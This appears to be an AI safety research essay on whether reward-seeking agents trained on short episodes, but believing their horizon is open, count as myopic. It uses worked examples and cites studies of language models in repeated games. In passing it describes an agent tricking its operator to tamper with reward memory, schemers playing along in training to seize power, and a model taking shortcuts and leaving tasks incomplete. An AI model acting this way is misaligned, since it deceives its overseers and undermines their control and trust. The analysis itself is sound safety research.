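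Even accurate world-models can differ on what the agent's reward is. One might define it as the number the operator enters, and another as the number in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit all the evidence. But an agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later alters the memory and raises the reward for the episode that has just ended. That agent would no longer treat the door as the point at which rewards become final.

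Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a program that reads the agent's actions and prints observations and rewards. During an episode, the program can use only ℓ cells of memory. Between episodes, it can use unlimited memory but can't print anything. The agent's prior gives each program a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 1/2, for example, a program that needs ten more cells than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

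A program whose rewards depend on outside events must compute those events during the episode, within its limited memory, because it can only print rewards then. A program that models the outside world as frozen until the door opens can postpone that computation until then, so the prior favours it. The frozen model is false, but in a sealed room it predicts the rewards correctly and gives the agent no reason to interfere with anything outside.

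The safety proof relies on several assumptions:

- The true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the possibilities that the agent considers. This makes the set of possibilities enormous and BoMAI impossible to run in practice.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can raise its reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

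Given these assumptions, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes this takes.

The evidence for the memory assumption is thin. In the journal version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked at ten standard simulated control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that had scored above the median and compared its width with the number of variables describing the task. Larger tasks mostly needed wider networks. Difficulty mattered too, since the two tasks with 24 variables, an ordinary and a hard version of the same walking problem, needed networks of width 400 and 1,600. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say that a better test would compare an environment with another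 that contains it.

Cohen and colleagues also make an informal argument about the period before the theorem takes effect. The agent will quickly learn from experience that it gets no further reward when the door opens early, and mentors can reinforce this. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. They hold that this belief about the door is enough to make the agent unambitious, even if it is otherwise well informed. This is plausible, since the lesson is simple and the agent encounters it often. But early experience with the door supports the operator model and the memory model equally, so it doesn't rule out the memory trick. Ruling that out would still require the prior, or an agent that doesn't know how its computer works.

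### Reading a horizon from choices

A trained neural network has no N to inspect and no explicit prior over world-models. The only way to tell what horizon it believes it faces may be to find a choice that agents with different horizons would make differently. The following example is invented.

An agent can collect 1 coin a minute. Alternatively, it can spend 8 minutes building a machine, collecting nothing meanwhile, and then get 3 coins a minute. Over H minutes, where H is at least 8, the totals are

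$$\text{collect: } H \qquad\qquad \text{build: } 3(H-8)$$

Collecting and building earn the same number of coins when the episode length H is 12 minutes. An agent that expects a longer episode should build, and one that expects a shorter episode should collect. If training episodes last ten minutes, collecting earns 10 coins and building earns 6. An agent that builds because it expects a long episode therefore earns 4 fewer coins than it would by collecting, and the training updates make it less likely to build.

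This correction happens only if training includes such a choice. Suppose training offers only machines that take 2 or 4 minutes to build and then yield 3 coins a minute. The break-even points for these are 3 and 6 minutes, so an agent that expects ten minutes and one that expects to run forever both build them at the start and earn the same reward. If training also offers machines that take 6 and 8 minutes to build, with break-even points of 9 and 12 minutes, agents that expect less than 9 minutes or more than 12 earn less reward. Agents that expect 9.5 and 11.5 minutes still earn the same. Training therefore constrains the believed horizon only to the range between the break-even points of the choices the agent faces.

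An agent that gets its first chance to build a 4-minute machine at minute five has only 5 minutes left, so building earns 3 coins and collecting earns 5. An agent with an open horizon therefore earns less when offers arrive late in the window, even if the machines are quick to build. The agent can learn the right response more easily if its inputs include the time remaining, as they did for some of the agents Pardo and colleagues trained.

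Rare choices exert little pressure. If only one episode in a thousand offers the 8-minute machine, an agent with an open horizon loses an average of 0.004 coins per episode out of roughly 10. If the same way of thinking also helped the agent, for example by making it collect coins slightly faster, that gain could easily outweigh the loss.

Even when training corrects the choice often, it doesn't settle why the agent chooses correctly. Five agents might learn the following, after which the developers let each of them run for an hour:

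| What the agent learned | Coins in a ten-minute window | Coins in a one-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| The episode ends at minute ten | 10 | 10 in the first ten minutes; training never showed it minute 11 |
| Always plan ten minutes ahead | 10 | 60 |
| Never build machines | 10 | 60 |
| The instructions state how long the episode lasts | 10 | 156, if they say one hour |
| The episode has no end in sight | 6 | 156 |

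Training with the 8-minute machine removes only the last agent. If training never offers the machine, all five agents earn 10 coins a window, so no update distinguishes them. The agent that never builds has no real belief about its horizon, although in this choice it behaves like an agent that expects ten minutes. Telling the two apart would require offering a machine that pays for itself within ten minutes.

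Training never corrects a belief directly, because updates depend only on what the agent does. If the ten-minute windows follow one another in the same world, and the machine survives from one to the next, an agent could correctly learn that the world continues after minute ten and still collect coins instead of building, because the updates for each window favour collecting. The choice of an agent that wants only the coins from its current window depends on whether it believes that window ends at minute ten, which may be less obvious when the world continues.

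### Carrying a horizon from training into use

In a 2019 comment on Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that agents would tend to look past the boundary by default. Dai had suggested that a model probably contains internal settings for how far-sighted it is, such as a discount rate or a planning horizon, and that ordinary updates would therefore keep turning these down until the model was fully myopic.

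Hubinger replied that this overlooked the episode boundary, since the discount factor applies only within an episode. He thought that if the boundary is messy, for instance because the agent works in the real world and its actions in one episode affect later ones, the natural generalisation would be to keep applying something like the same discount factor after the boundary.

The coin machine shows how much the boundary matters. Suppose an agent values a coin one minute from now at 0.9 of a coin today, and so on for each further minute. If it counts only the ten-minute window, collecting is worth about 6.5 and building about 2.5, so it collects. If it keeps the same discount factor but ignores the boundary, collecting is worth

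$$1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \cdots = 10$$

and building is worth

$$3\,(0.9^8 + 0.9^9 + \cdots) = 0.9^8 \times 30 \approx 12.9$$

so it builds. Nothing about its discounting has changed. Murphy's interpretation of the discount factor makes the result stranger, since 0.9 then means a 10% chance of ending each minute and an average length of ten minutes. An agent that is certain of ten minutes should collect, while one that expects ten minutes on average but isn't sure should build. It has a 43% chance of lasting long enough to finish the machine, and if it does, it can expect ten more minutes at 3 coins each. A believed horizon is therefore not always a single number, and an agent that is merely unsure when its episode will end may choose as though it expects a long one.

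Dai answered that he had mostly been thinking of an Oracle (a system that only answers questions) trained by supervised learning, without the steps and discounting of reinforcement learning. To look beyond the current question, such a system would need a separate way of weighing later episodes. He expected updates to remove it because it would worsen performance on the current episode. Dai and Hubinger were partly talking about different systems. Their remaining disagreement depends on whether looking past the boundary worsens the agent's performance within it. It does when training offers the 8-minute machine, so updates can correct the long-sightedness, as Dai expected. If long-sighted agents do just as well within each window, updates don't correct Hubinger's extension of the discount factor. Neither had evidence about how often real training falls into each case, and answering that question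 needs experiments on actual models.

In deployment there may also be no reward at all. Redwood Research considers it ambiguous what an agent seeking "reward on the current episode" will do when its model of the world contains no such reward, but suggests two reasons it might keep behaving as it did in training. Developers may keep training it during deployment, so that it still receives rewards, or the agent may act on the possibility that it is still in training, however strong the evidence that it isn't.

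An agent of the second kind would imagine the most likely way its present situation could be a training episode, based on the episodes it has seen. Its training set is therefore a guide to the horizon it believes it faces, even when nobody is training it. One reason to expect such agents, according to Redwood Research, is that an agent that relaxes whenever it thinks it has left training will sometimes be wrong and lose reward. Redwood Research adds that this pressure may be weak. If the agent later becomes more confident that it is in deployment than it ever was during training, training never penalised the relaxed behaviour that such confidence would bring.

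Suppose developers who trained the coin agent on ten-minute windows now run it for an hour. To decide how long its episode is, the agent considers which of its actions would share a reward if this were training. If it divides the hour into six windows, it never builds, and collects 60 coins. If it treats the whole hour as one unusually long episode, it builds at once and collects 156. Both answers fit its training, because every episode it saw was ten minutes long. Redwood Research thinks a key question in judging whether such an agent would try to take over, once it has dangerous abilities, is how long it thinks its episode is.

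Details of the deployment could affect which horizon the agent believes it faces. A separate instruction every ten minutes would resemble the old windows, while a single instruction to earn as much as possible by the end of the hour would suggest one episode. A notes file that carries work forward might also suggest a long episode, particularly if no such file survived a reset in training.

### When the open horizon is true

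An agent may be right to treat its whole deployment as one long episode. If developers leave the coin agent running for an hour, the agent that expects an hour is correct, and the agent that expects ten minutes forgoes 96 coins. If they leave it running for a month with no plan to stop, an open horizon reasonably describes its situation.

The developers may also have wanted the agent to plan beyond its ten-minute training episodes. Carlsmith distinguishes training a model on long episodes from using short episodes to create a model that optimises over long periods. Developers taking the second approach would regard an agent that never planned past minute ten as a failure. They might teach it to read the length of the job from its instructions, so that it collects coins when it has ten minutes and builds when it has an hour. Its believed horizon would then be accurate in both cases, though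 its training horizon never exceeded ten minutes.

When no reward follows an agent's actions in deployment, the agent can be right or wrong about when someone will stop or reset it, but no other fact determines whether its "current episode" lasts ten minutes or a month. An agent that cares only about its current episode must still treat some period as that episode, and it can choose the whole run without any false beliefs about what will happen.

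## Whether a system trained on short episodes that believes its horizon is open is myopic

An episode-reward seeker is a system whose only final goal is reward on its current episode. Suppose developers trained one on short episodes, and it now expects its present episode to go on indefinitely. This system is myopic if the word describes training, but not if it describes reasoning or behaviour. If the word describes goals, the answer depends on whether "the current episode" means the period that training would actually reward or the period the system believes the episode covers.

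### What the system does at the button

The button in *Open Problems with Myopia* gives an agent +1 reward in the episode in which it presses and −10 in the next. An episode-reward seeker that knows its episode is about to end will press, since it doesn't care about the −10. Now suppose it isn't sure. Let p be the probability it gives to the next round belonging to the same episode as this one. From pressing, it expects

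$$1 - 10p$$

and from refraining it expects 0, so it refrains once p exceeds 0.1. With an open horizon, p is close to 1 and pressing looks like a loss of about 9.

An agent that gives an 11% probability to its episode continuing would refrain from pressing Xu and Hubinger's button, because the loss is ten times the gain. If a button gave +1 now and −1.25 in the next round, the agent would refrain only if that probability, p, exceeded 0.8. An agent with p = 0.5 would refrain at the first button and press the second, so one choice shows only whether p is above or below that button's threshold.

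A reader of the post doubted that "episode" was the right word. The reader found it very weird that an action could change the reward in a later episode, and didn't see the agents in different episodes as the same agent. Another commenter answered that the example breaks the independence of episodes on purpose, to expose non-myopia that would otherwise stay hidden. But if the agent has only met independent episodes, it may react as the reader did and take a link between two rounds as evidence that they belong to one episode. Learning how the button works might then push p above 0.1, in which case the experimenter would have changed the belief the experiment was supposed to measure.

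Xu and Hubinger also describe an agent that doesn't know which time step it occupies. In this version, pressing gives −10 to all agents in time steps after 1,000. Xu and Hubinger conclude that the agent will refrain if it gives more than 10% probability to being past step 1,000. The calculation is the same as before, with that probability in place of p.

Their 10% threshold depends on the unstated assumption that the penalty reaches the same agent that pressed, since the agent cares only about its own time step. If an agent presses at step 1,500 and the penalty applies to that step too, it ends up with −9, and the threshold is right. If the penalty applies only to steps after the press, agents at step 1,500 and step 5 both lose nothing by pressing, so both should press whatever they think about their position. The agent might instead reason that agents at other steps will choose as it does,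 so that refraining means the earlier agents refrained too. The threshold would then be 10% only if one press does as much harm as a thousand. If each earlier press subtracted another 10, a far smaller probability would be enough to make the agent refrain. Uncertainty about where the episode ends doesn't raise this problem, because the agent that presses receives the −10 in what it takes to be its own episode.

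Another of their examples has two myopic agents, Alice and Bob, who each want only their own payoff in a single game. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one defects against a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If there is a 50% chance that the game swaps their actions, defecting against a cooperator is worth the average of 2 and −1, or 0.5, which is less than the 1 from cooperating. Both therefore cooperate, though neither cares about the other. Xu and Hubinger say that this kind of uncertainty "generates non-myopic actions from myopic motivations", a description that also fits an episode-reward seeker with an open horizon.

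### Three beliefs that "open horizon" can cover

Saying that a system has an open horizon could mean that it expects the world to continue, that it expects to continue itself, or that it expects the episode it is rewarded for to continue. For example, a shop assistant whose bonus depends only on today's sales can press customers into buying things they will regret, which raises today's sales but keeps those customers away tomorrow. The bonus gives her no reason to hold back, even though she knows that the shop will open tomorrow and that she will be working there. It would give her one if she thought it covered the whole month.

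An episode-reward seeker at the button is in the same position. It may know that the button, the people who hand out rewards, and it itself will all still be there in the next round, with its memory intact. If it also knows that the next round is a new episode, it presses the button. Abram Demski had at first treated myopia and episodes as the same thing, but in *Defining Myopia* he distinguished not remembering the past from not looking ahead, and allowed that a myopic agent can have a memory.

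For agents with other goals, different beliefs matter. An agent that wants reward for itself in any episode will refrain if it expects to be there for the next round, regardless of where the episode ends. An agent that wants as many gold coins as possible to exist will refrain from pressing a button that destroys ten coins tomorrow if it believes the coins would otherwise outlast it, even if it expects its developers to switch it off tonight.

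It isn't obvious what a language model would count as itself. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) suggests that early in reinforcement learning a model may pursue reward for every instance that shares its weights, because its pretraining text tends to refer to an AI in the singular, by its model name. Such a model could know where its episode ends and still give up reward in that episode for the sake of other instances that it regards as itself. To an observer, it would look like a model that seeks only its own episode's reward but believes its horizon is open.

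Under Redwood Research's shared-reward definition, an episode can span several transcripts, so it can also continue after an agent has stopped. Suppose one instance of a model drafts a report, another edits it, and a grader scores the result. The drafting instance will be gone before the editing starts, but if it seeks reward on the episode, it has a reason to leave helpful notes. An episode-reward seeker can therefore have an open horizon, in the relevant sense, without expecting to survive.

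### Four systems and the effect of the truth

The believed horizon and the valued horizon can each be short or long, which gives four systems. In the table, every system counts only the effects of its own press, and the episode actually ends before the next round.

| | Values only the current episode | Also values later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the episode is about to end | Presses. Already has the truth, and keeps pressing | Refrains. Already has the truth, and keeps refraining |
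| Believes the episode is open | Refrains. Presses after learning the truth | Refrains. Keeps refraining after learning the truth |

Three of the four systems refrain, so refraining doesn't reveal whether a system has an open horizon or long-term goals. Changing the system's belief does help, because a far-sighted act will stop if it rested on a false belief and continue if it rested on what the system values. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) use the same logic to measure how far a model seeks reward, by changing what it believes.

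The difference between belief and value also applies within a single episode. Redwood Research notes that when a model seeks only the return on its current action, the reason isn't a belief that the episode is short. Learning that the episode is longer than it thought wouldn't make such a model care about the rest of it.

But a system that keeps refraining after someone corrects its belief may still have no long-term goals. Xu and Hubinger consider a superrational agent, which expects similar agents to make the same decision it does. If the agents in all episodes press, each one after the first gets 1 − 10 = −9, whereas each gets 0 if none of them presses. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice therefore counts refraining as worth 9 more than pressing. In general, it will refrain if doing so raises the probability it assigns to its predecessor having refrained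 by more than 0.1, because it gives up 1 for a chance of avoiding a loss of 10. This agent cares only about its own episode and knows where that episode ends, so it has no false belief to correct. Xu and Hubinger suggest a deliberately limited decision theory as a remedy.

They also point out that an agent could have the short-term goal of not pressing the button. Such an agent would refrain in every episode without weighing any later reward, and information about the boundary would not change its behavior.

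An agent may also fail to believe what its developers tell it. Redwood Research discusses this problem for tests in which developers honestly offer a model control over its own training, to see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The model has little reason to trust the offer, since the developers could interrupt it and train against whatever it did. The same problem arises when someone tells a model that its episode is ending now. If the model keeps refraining, it may just think that the statement is a trick.

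Training may remove some of these causes of refraining more easily than others. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects ordinary policy-gradient training to discourage reward-seeking agents from cooperating with their own copies, if training includes relevant situations. The commenter still worries about agents that reason about who or where they are, because training seems to discourage this weakly or not at all. This is an informal guess, but it is consistent with the arithmetic of the coin machine, where updates corrected an open horizon only if the agent often faced choices in which that horizon reduced its reward.

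### Demski's formal definition

Demski thought that no single quantity could describe what a myopic agent optimises, so he defined a "generalized objective", which can weight rewards differently for each decision. For decision n, the objective supplies a function f_n, where f_n(i) is the weight given to reward i. The table applies his examples to the button, assuming that each episode contains one decision and one reward.

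| Objective | Weight that decision n gives to reward i | At the button | Dynamically consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 if i = n, otherwise 0 | Presses | No |
| Back-scratching | 1 if i = n + 1, otherwise 0 | Refrains | No |
| Episodic myopia | 1 if i and n are in the same episode, otherwise 0 | Presses | No |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Falls with the delay, as in 1/(1 + i − n) | Refrains | No |
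| Exponential discounting | c to the power i − n, with c usually below 1 | Refrains if c is above 0.1 | Yes |
| "Self-defeating" | 1 if i = n, −1 for a neighbouring reward, otherwise 0 | Presses | No |

An objective is dynamically consistent if a single list of weights, one for each reward, would work for every decision. Demski proposes calling an objective myopic if it isn't dynamically consistent. Hyperbolic discounting isn't. Suppose an agent that uses the weights in the table can have 10 coins at some step or 14 coins one step later. Eleven steps before the 10 coins arrive, they are worth 10/12, or 0.83, and the 14 coins are worth 14/13, or 1.08, so the agent plans to wait. One step before, the 10 coins are worth 5 and the 14 coins are worth 4.67, so it takes the 10. When it made the plan, the agent would have prevented this later switch if it could.

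This never happens with exponential discounting. The weights depend on n, but moving from one decision to the next multiplies them all by the same number, which doesn't change which action is best. Episodic myopia fails because decisions in different episodes have different objectives. In episode 5, the agent gives no weight to the −10 that its press causes in episode 6, but in episode 6 it gives that −10 full weight.

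Demski wanted to capture a broad cluster of cases, and his test doesn't sort agents by whether they press the button. The back-scratching agent, which cares only about the next reward, counts as myopic but doesn't press it. An exponential discounter with c = 0.05 counts as non-myopic but does press it, since it expects 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from doing so.

A larger gap for present purposes is that the test doesn't cover belief. If the agent simply picks the best action a by its own weights, it picks the one with the highest value of

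$$\sum_i f_n(i)\,\mathbb{E}_n[\,r_i \mid a\,]$$

where the expectation is the agent's forecast of reward i if it takes action a. The weights f_n describe what the agent values, and the forecasts describe what it believes. Demski's test applies only to the weights, so two agents with the same weights get the same verdict even if one expects the world to end tomorrow.

Episodic myopia complicates this, because its weights depend on where the episode ends, and the agent may be wrong about that. Let p_n(i) be the probability, according to the agent at decision n, that reward i belongs to its current episode. If the rewards themselves don't depend on where the boundary falls, the agent chooses as though p_n(i) were its weight on reward i. An agent with a fully open horizon gives every later reward a weight of 1, whichever decision it is making, and therefore chooses like a dynamically consistent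 agent. (Demski would probably exclude these weights on other grounds, since he suggests that an objective's weights should have a finite sum.)

An agent that is unsure when its episode will end can also make time-consistent choices. Murphy interprets γ as implying a constant chance of ending at each step, so p_n(i) = γ^(i − n), which is exponential discounting. In *Partial Agency*, Demski starts from discounting instead and says that it creates a "soft" episode boundary, because rewards far enough ahead matter so little that they might as well belong to a different episode.

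A system that believes its horizon is open is myopic if Demski's test is applied to what it values, but not if the test is applied to the weights an observer would infer from its choices. An observer who sees only the choices can't tell which set of weights is the real one.

### The verdict under each definition

| Sense of "myopic" | What it depends on | Verdict on a system trained on short episodes with an open horizon |
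|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | Which results training credits to an action | Myopic |
| Episodic myopia | Whether the system cares about anything after its current episode | Myopic by its goal; not myopic by which actual rewards sway its choices |
| Myopic cognition | Whether the system's reasoning gives weight to later results | Not myopic |
| Behavioural myopia | Whether the system refuses to give up reward now for more later | Not myopic while the belief lasts |

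The training is easy to call myopic, but we learn little about the system from that label, because the same short episodes could have produced any of the four systems in the earlier table. The label also assumes that training was in fact short-sighted, which the nominal episode length doesn't guarantee. By the strictest usage, a training procedure is myopic only if γ = 0, so training on ten-minute episodes without discounting isn't myopic.

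The system does not, however, have myopic cognition, because it plans for results beyond anything its training rewarded. Xu and Hubinger's stated intuition is that a myopic agent will never sacrifice utility now for utility later, and the system makes such a sacrifice when it refrains from pressing the button. Myopic cognition has no settled definition, though, and a looser reading might count any reasoning that serves a short-term goal, including this system's.

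Hubinger had asked for something stricter in a comment on *Defining Myopia*. He distinguished objectives about states of the world, the agent's own experience, and the agent's output. He wanted the last kind, in which the agent scores its output without considering what the output will cause. Demski worried that any goal about the world could be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output by its expected results. Hubinger replied that he meant a function of the output "that doesn't go through the consequences of said output".

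An agent that met this standard would make the same choice even if it believed its episode was endless, because its choice wouldn't depend on any forecast of later reward. None of the four systems in the table meets the standard. Even the system that presses does so to get a consequence, the +1. An agent that imitates a human would be closer to what Hubinger had in mind, because it would press if it predicted that the human would press.

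Demski offers a behavioural definition of myopia as refusing certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make some parties better off and none worse off. In the button example, if nobody ever presses, the first episode gives up 1 and every later episode gets 0 instead of −9, which is a Pareto improvement for the later episodes. The open-horizon system takes this improvement and so wouldn't count as myopic, although it does so only because it thinks those episodes are a single episode. Demski wasn't satisfied with this definition because it describes what a myopic agent fails to do but not what it is trying to do.

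### The case for calling it myopic, and the case against

People don't usually redefine someone's goals because of a factual mistake. Someone who intends to eat only her own lunch, and takes a colleague's identical box from the fridge, hasn't started wanting other people's food, and she will put it back when she sees the name on the lid. The system with an open horizon similarly values only the reward from one episode and is wrong about which rewards belong to that episode. If it learns that the next round is a new episode, it presses the button, and it has no reason to resist learning this, since the information helps it get the reward it values. A system that values later episodes would still not press the button, however much it knew. Using the same word for both would hide that accurate information is enough to change the first system's behavior, while changing the second's requires different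 goals.

On the other side, people introduced the word to predict what a system will do, above all whether it will give up something now for a later gain. The open-horizon system will. Calling it myopic suggests that it won't, which is wrong for as long as the belief lasts, and that may be the system's whole period of use. A strange enough belief can matter more than the goal for predicting behavior, and Redwood Research makes a choice of this kind in comparing the dangers of different goals. In a speculative case it attributes to Carlsmith, a myopic AI believes that it is in a simulation, which a future AI that has already taken over designed to reward helping with a takeover. The myopic AI's goal is still short-sighted, but Redwood Research counts it with the schemers, the systems that play along in training as part of a plan to gain power, and not with the reward-seekers.

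Whether such a system is myopic depends mainly on how easily its belief would change. If the developers can correct the belief with a sentence in the instructions, the difference between belief and value has practical consequences, and "myopic in its goals" is an informative description. If no evidence would change the belief, then p_n(i) is 1 in every situation the system meets, and it makes the same choices as a system that values all later rewards equally, though the two might still differ internally. Most real cases probably lie in between. For example, a model could accept clear statements about where its episode ends but return to a default belief when nobody mentions the boundary.

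"Myopic" without a qualifier is therefore a poor description of this system. It values only one episode but acts as if its horizon is open, and these two properties have different causes and require different tests.

### The real episode and the one the system pictures

The lunch-box argument assumes that the system can be wrong about its episode. That makes sense if its goal concerns the real episode, meaning the rewards that training would actually credit to its present actions. But its goal might instead concern the episode as it pictures it, whether or not that picture is accurate. The two goals could earn the same reward in training, because the system had learned to picture its episodes correctly, but lead to different behavior later if its picture became wrong.

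An extension of the button example separates a goal about the real episode from a goal about whatever episode the system pictures. Suppose a system with p = 0.5 can give up some reward to find out whether the next round belongs to its episode. Without the information, it refrains and gets 0. With it, the system finds half the time that the next round is a new episode, presses, and gets 1. The other half of the time it refrains. The information is therefore worth up to 0.5 to a system whose goal concerns the real episode. If the system's episode is whatever it pictures, it has nothing to find out and wouldn't give up any reward. The test works only on a system that is unsure, since a system with p = 1 expects no gain from the information whichever goal it has.

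A system that believes its horizon is open is episodically myopic if its goal concerns the real episode, though it is mistaken about when that episode ends. If its goal instead concerns the episode as it believes it to be, the system is still episodically myopic, but the label is nearly uninformative. A system that believed all of history was its current episode would also meet the definition, and it would have nothing outside the episode to disregard. The phrase "cares only about the current episode" limits what a system does only if something other than the system's own beliefs determines where the episode ends.

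During training, the update rule does this. In deployment without updates, nothing may do so, in which case the table of four systems contains no truth that the system with the open horizon could be told. Its developers could still tell it that every training episode lasted ten minutes and that no reward will follow its present actions. If it treats its whole run as the episode, it could accept both facts and go on refraining. It would not be mistaken, and it would not be myopic in any sense that predicts its behaviour.

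## How to test which horizon a language model acts on

To learn whether a model's belief or its values kept it from pressing the button, a researcher has to change the belief without changing the values. It is hard to tell whether the belief changed, because a model can read a sentence about its episode and not act as though it were true.

### Running short of context

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens. A coding agent that works for hours can fill this window, so the space left gives it a kind of horizon. Unlike the length of a game described in a prompt, this horizon is part of the model's real situation.

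Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5, running in the company's coding agent Devin, was the first model its engineers had seen keep track of its own context window. As the model approached the limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it had plenty of room, which Cognition called "context anxiety". Its estimates of the tokens it had left were very precise but consistently too low. Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop it from wrapping up early, so the engineers repeated them at the end.

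Cognition enabled a million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens, and the model behaved normally, without the shortcuts. At the cap, it had used only a fifth of the window it appeared to expect. The change lengthened the model's believed horizon without lengthening the run, which suggests that the model had hurried because of what it believed about the remaining space, not because of a lasting preference for quick work.

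Cognition gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The model may also have learned a habit of finishing up when its context window looks full, without expecting anything in particular to happen next.

The episode also doesn't have to end when the context window does. In the same month, Anthropic released a feature that clears old tool results from the window as the limit approaches, so that an agent can continue. Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to files without prompting, for the user and for its own later use, and did so more when it was close to the limit. In some cases it spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. An agent that expected all work to stop at the limit would have little use for notes to itself. But Cognition suspects that the model learned in training to store information outside its window. If so, it may write the notes out of habit, and they are only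 weak evidence that it expects to continue.

### Games with a stated end

Repeated games let researchers set the horizon directly. In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If both players know which round is last, a player who wants points defects in that round, because nobody can punish the defection afterwards. The players can foresee this, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

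An uncertain end changes the calculation. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good. The expected totals are

$$\text{cooperate throughout: } \frac{3}{1-\delta} \qquad\qquad \text{defect from the start: } 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Cooperation gives a higher total score when δ is above 1/2. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with δ above and below 1/2. They put two copies of each language model among 20 agents that followed fixed strategies, and let the more successful strategies multiply over five phases. Every prompt included the payoffs, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round, and an instruction to maximise total score. The table shows the models' cooperation rates next to the totals from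 the formula.

| Stated chance of ending each round | Points from cooperating | Points from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour follows the stated horizon. In the last tournament, where each match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, it cooperated only 2% of the time. About three-quarters of all moves were opening moves, which a model makes before it has seen its opponent act, so Gemini almost never cooperated even then. Its defection therefore can't be fully explained by the defectors it kept meeting, although by the end the only other strategy left was one that opens by defecting.

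GPT-4o mini is harder to interpret. It may not have taken the 75% chance of ending seriously, or it may have preferred cooperation to points or failed to work out what the number implied. Payne and Alloui-Cros asked for a written reason with every move, and in one case the model cited the 75% chance but cooperated anyway, to build trust in case the game went on. In that case it had read the number, but its choice didn't depend on it. They ran each tournament only once, and both models are now old.

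Telling players the probability that a game will continue can produce different behaviour from telling them its exact length, even when the average length is the same. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) compared the two in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, using the design of an earlier study of human players. Some sessions continued after each round with probability 0, 0.5 or 0.75, and others had a known length equal to the matching average of 1, 2 or 4 rounds. The human players cooperated 38% of the time when the game had a 75% chance of continuing, and 21% of the time when they knew it would last four rounds. The six language models also cooperated more when future interaction was possible, but they applied such rules more rigidly than people and responded less to changes in the game. As with the coin machine, a test that reports only an expected length would miss the difference between a known length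 and an uncertain one.

Some models seem to respond to the kind of horizon without calculating anything from it. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), an instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more under an indefinite horizon than under a finite one. The difference was 1.8 to 3.3 game tokens, depending on how much randomness was allowed in the model's answers. Smaller models and models without instruction training responded the same way under both horizons. None of the models reasoned backwards from the last round.

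Larger models can do at least one step of that reasoning. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and told them that the prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, stayed above 54% through round 9, and then dropped to 0% in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 started at or near 100% and still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, compared with 10 to 20% for people, typically. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate never rose above 3%.

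Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop is good evidence that it acted on the stated end, although a player who reasoned all the way back from the last round would have defected much earlier. Claude Opus 4.6 may have valued cooperation for its own sake, and Affonso finds references to fairness in the reasoning of Anthropic's models even in the final round. But he acknowledges that these models may just not tend to use backward induction for such choices. GPT-5 Nano's results are the weakest evidence about its horizon, because a model that considers only the present round and a model that reasons back perfectly from round 10 would both defect throughout.

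Researchers can also confuse the length of a run with the horizon the model believes it has. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) distinguishes the two. Its code stops each game after 10 periods but the prompt doesn't mention this, so the paper describes the game as finite for the researcher and indefinite for the agent. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects this confusion in its own first version. The models had cooperated 89 to 95% of the time through all 15 rounds, and the first version compared this with the prediction for players who know when the game ends. But the prompts had shown only the current round number, and sustained cooperation can be rational for a player who doesn't know which round is last.

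Even in a well-designed game, the points have no value outside the game and the ten rounds exist only within the prompt. Better prompts won't change this. Gemini 3 Pro's defection in round 10 shows that it can work out what a player with ten rounds should do, but it might do that equally well while playing a character whose horizon it doesn't share. If a model seeks reward on its current episode, that episode is probably the whole transcript, and its best move is whichever one it expects a grader to like, which could be a shrewd move or a friendly one.

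### Less now against more later

Asking a language model whether it would rather have 10 coins today or 14 next month is a weak test of its time preference, for the same reason as the games. The model receives no coins, so its answer may copy how people in its training text answer, or reflect what a helpful assistant should recommend. A sounder test would build the choice between a smaller, earlier gain and a larger, later one into the task the model is doing.

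Suppose an agent has to convert as many files as it can, and each takes 5,000 tokens by hand. It could first write a script for C tokens, after which each file takes 1,000. With B tokens left, it converts B/5,000 files by hand or (B − C)/1,000 with the script, so the script is better when

$$B > 1.25\,C$$

A researcher could offer the choice many times with scripts that need different numbers of tokens. An agent that accepts one needing 40,000 tokens and refuses one needing 48,000 acts as if it had between 50,000 and 60,000 left. The researcher can then change the displayed budget while keeping the real one fixed, as Cognition did. If the switching point moves with the displayed budget, the agent is acting on that number. If it stays where it was, the agent relies on some other estimate or on habit.

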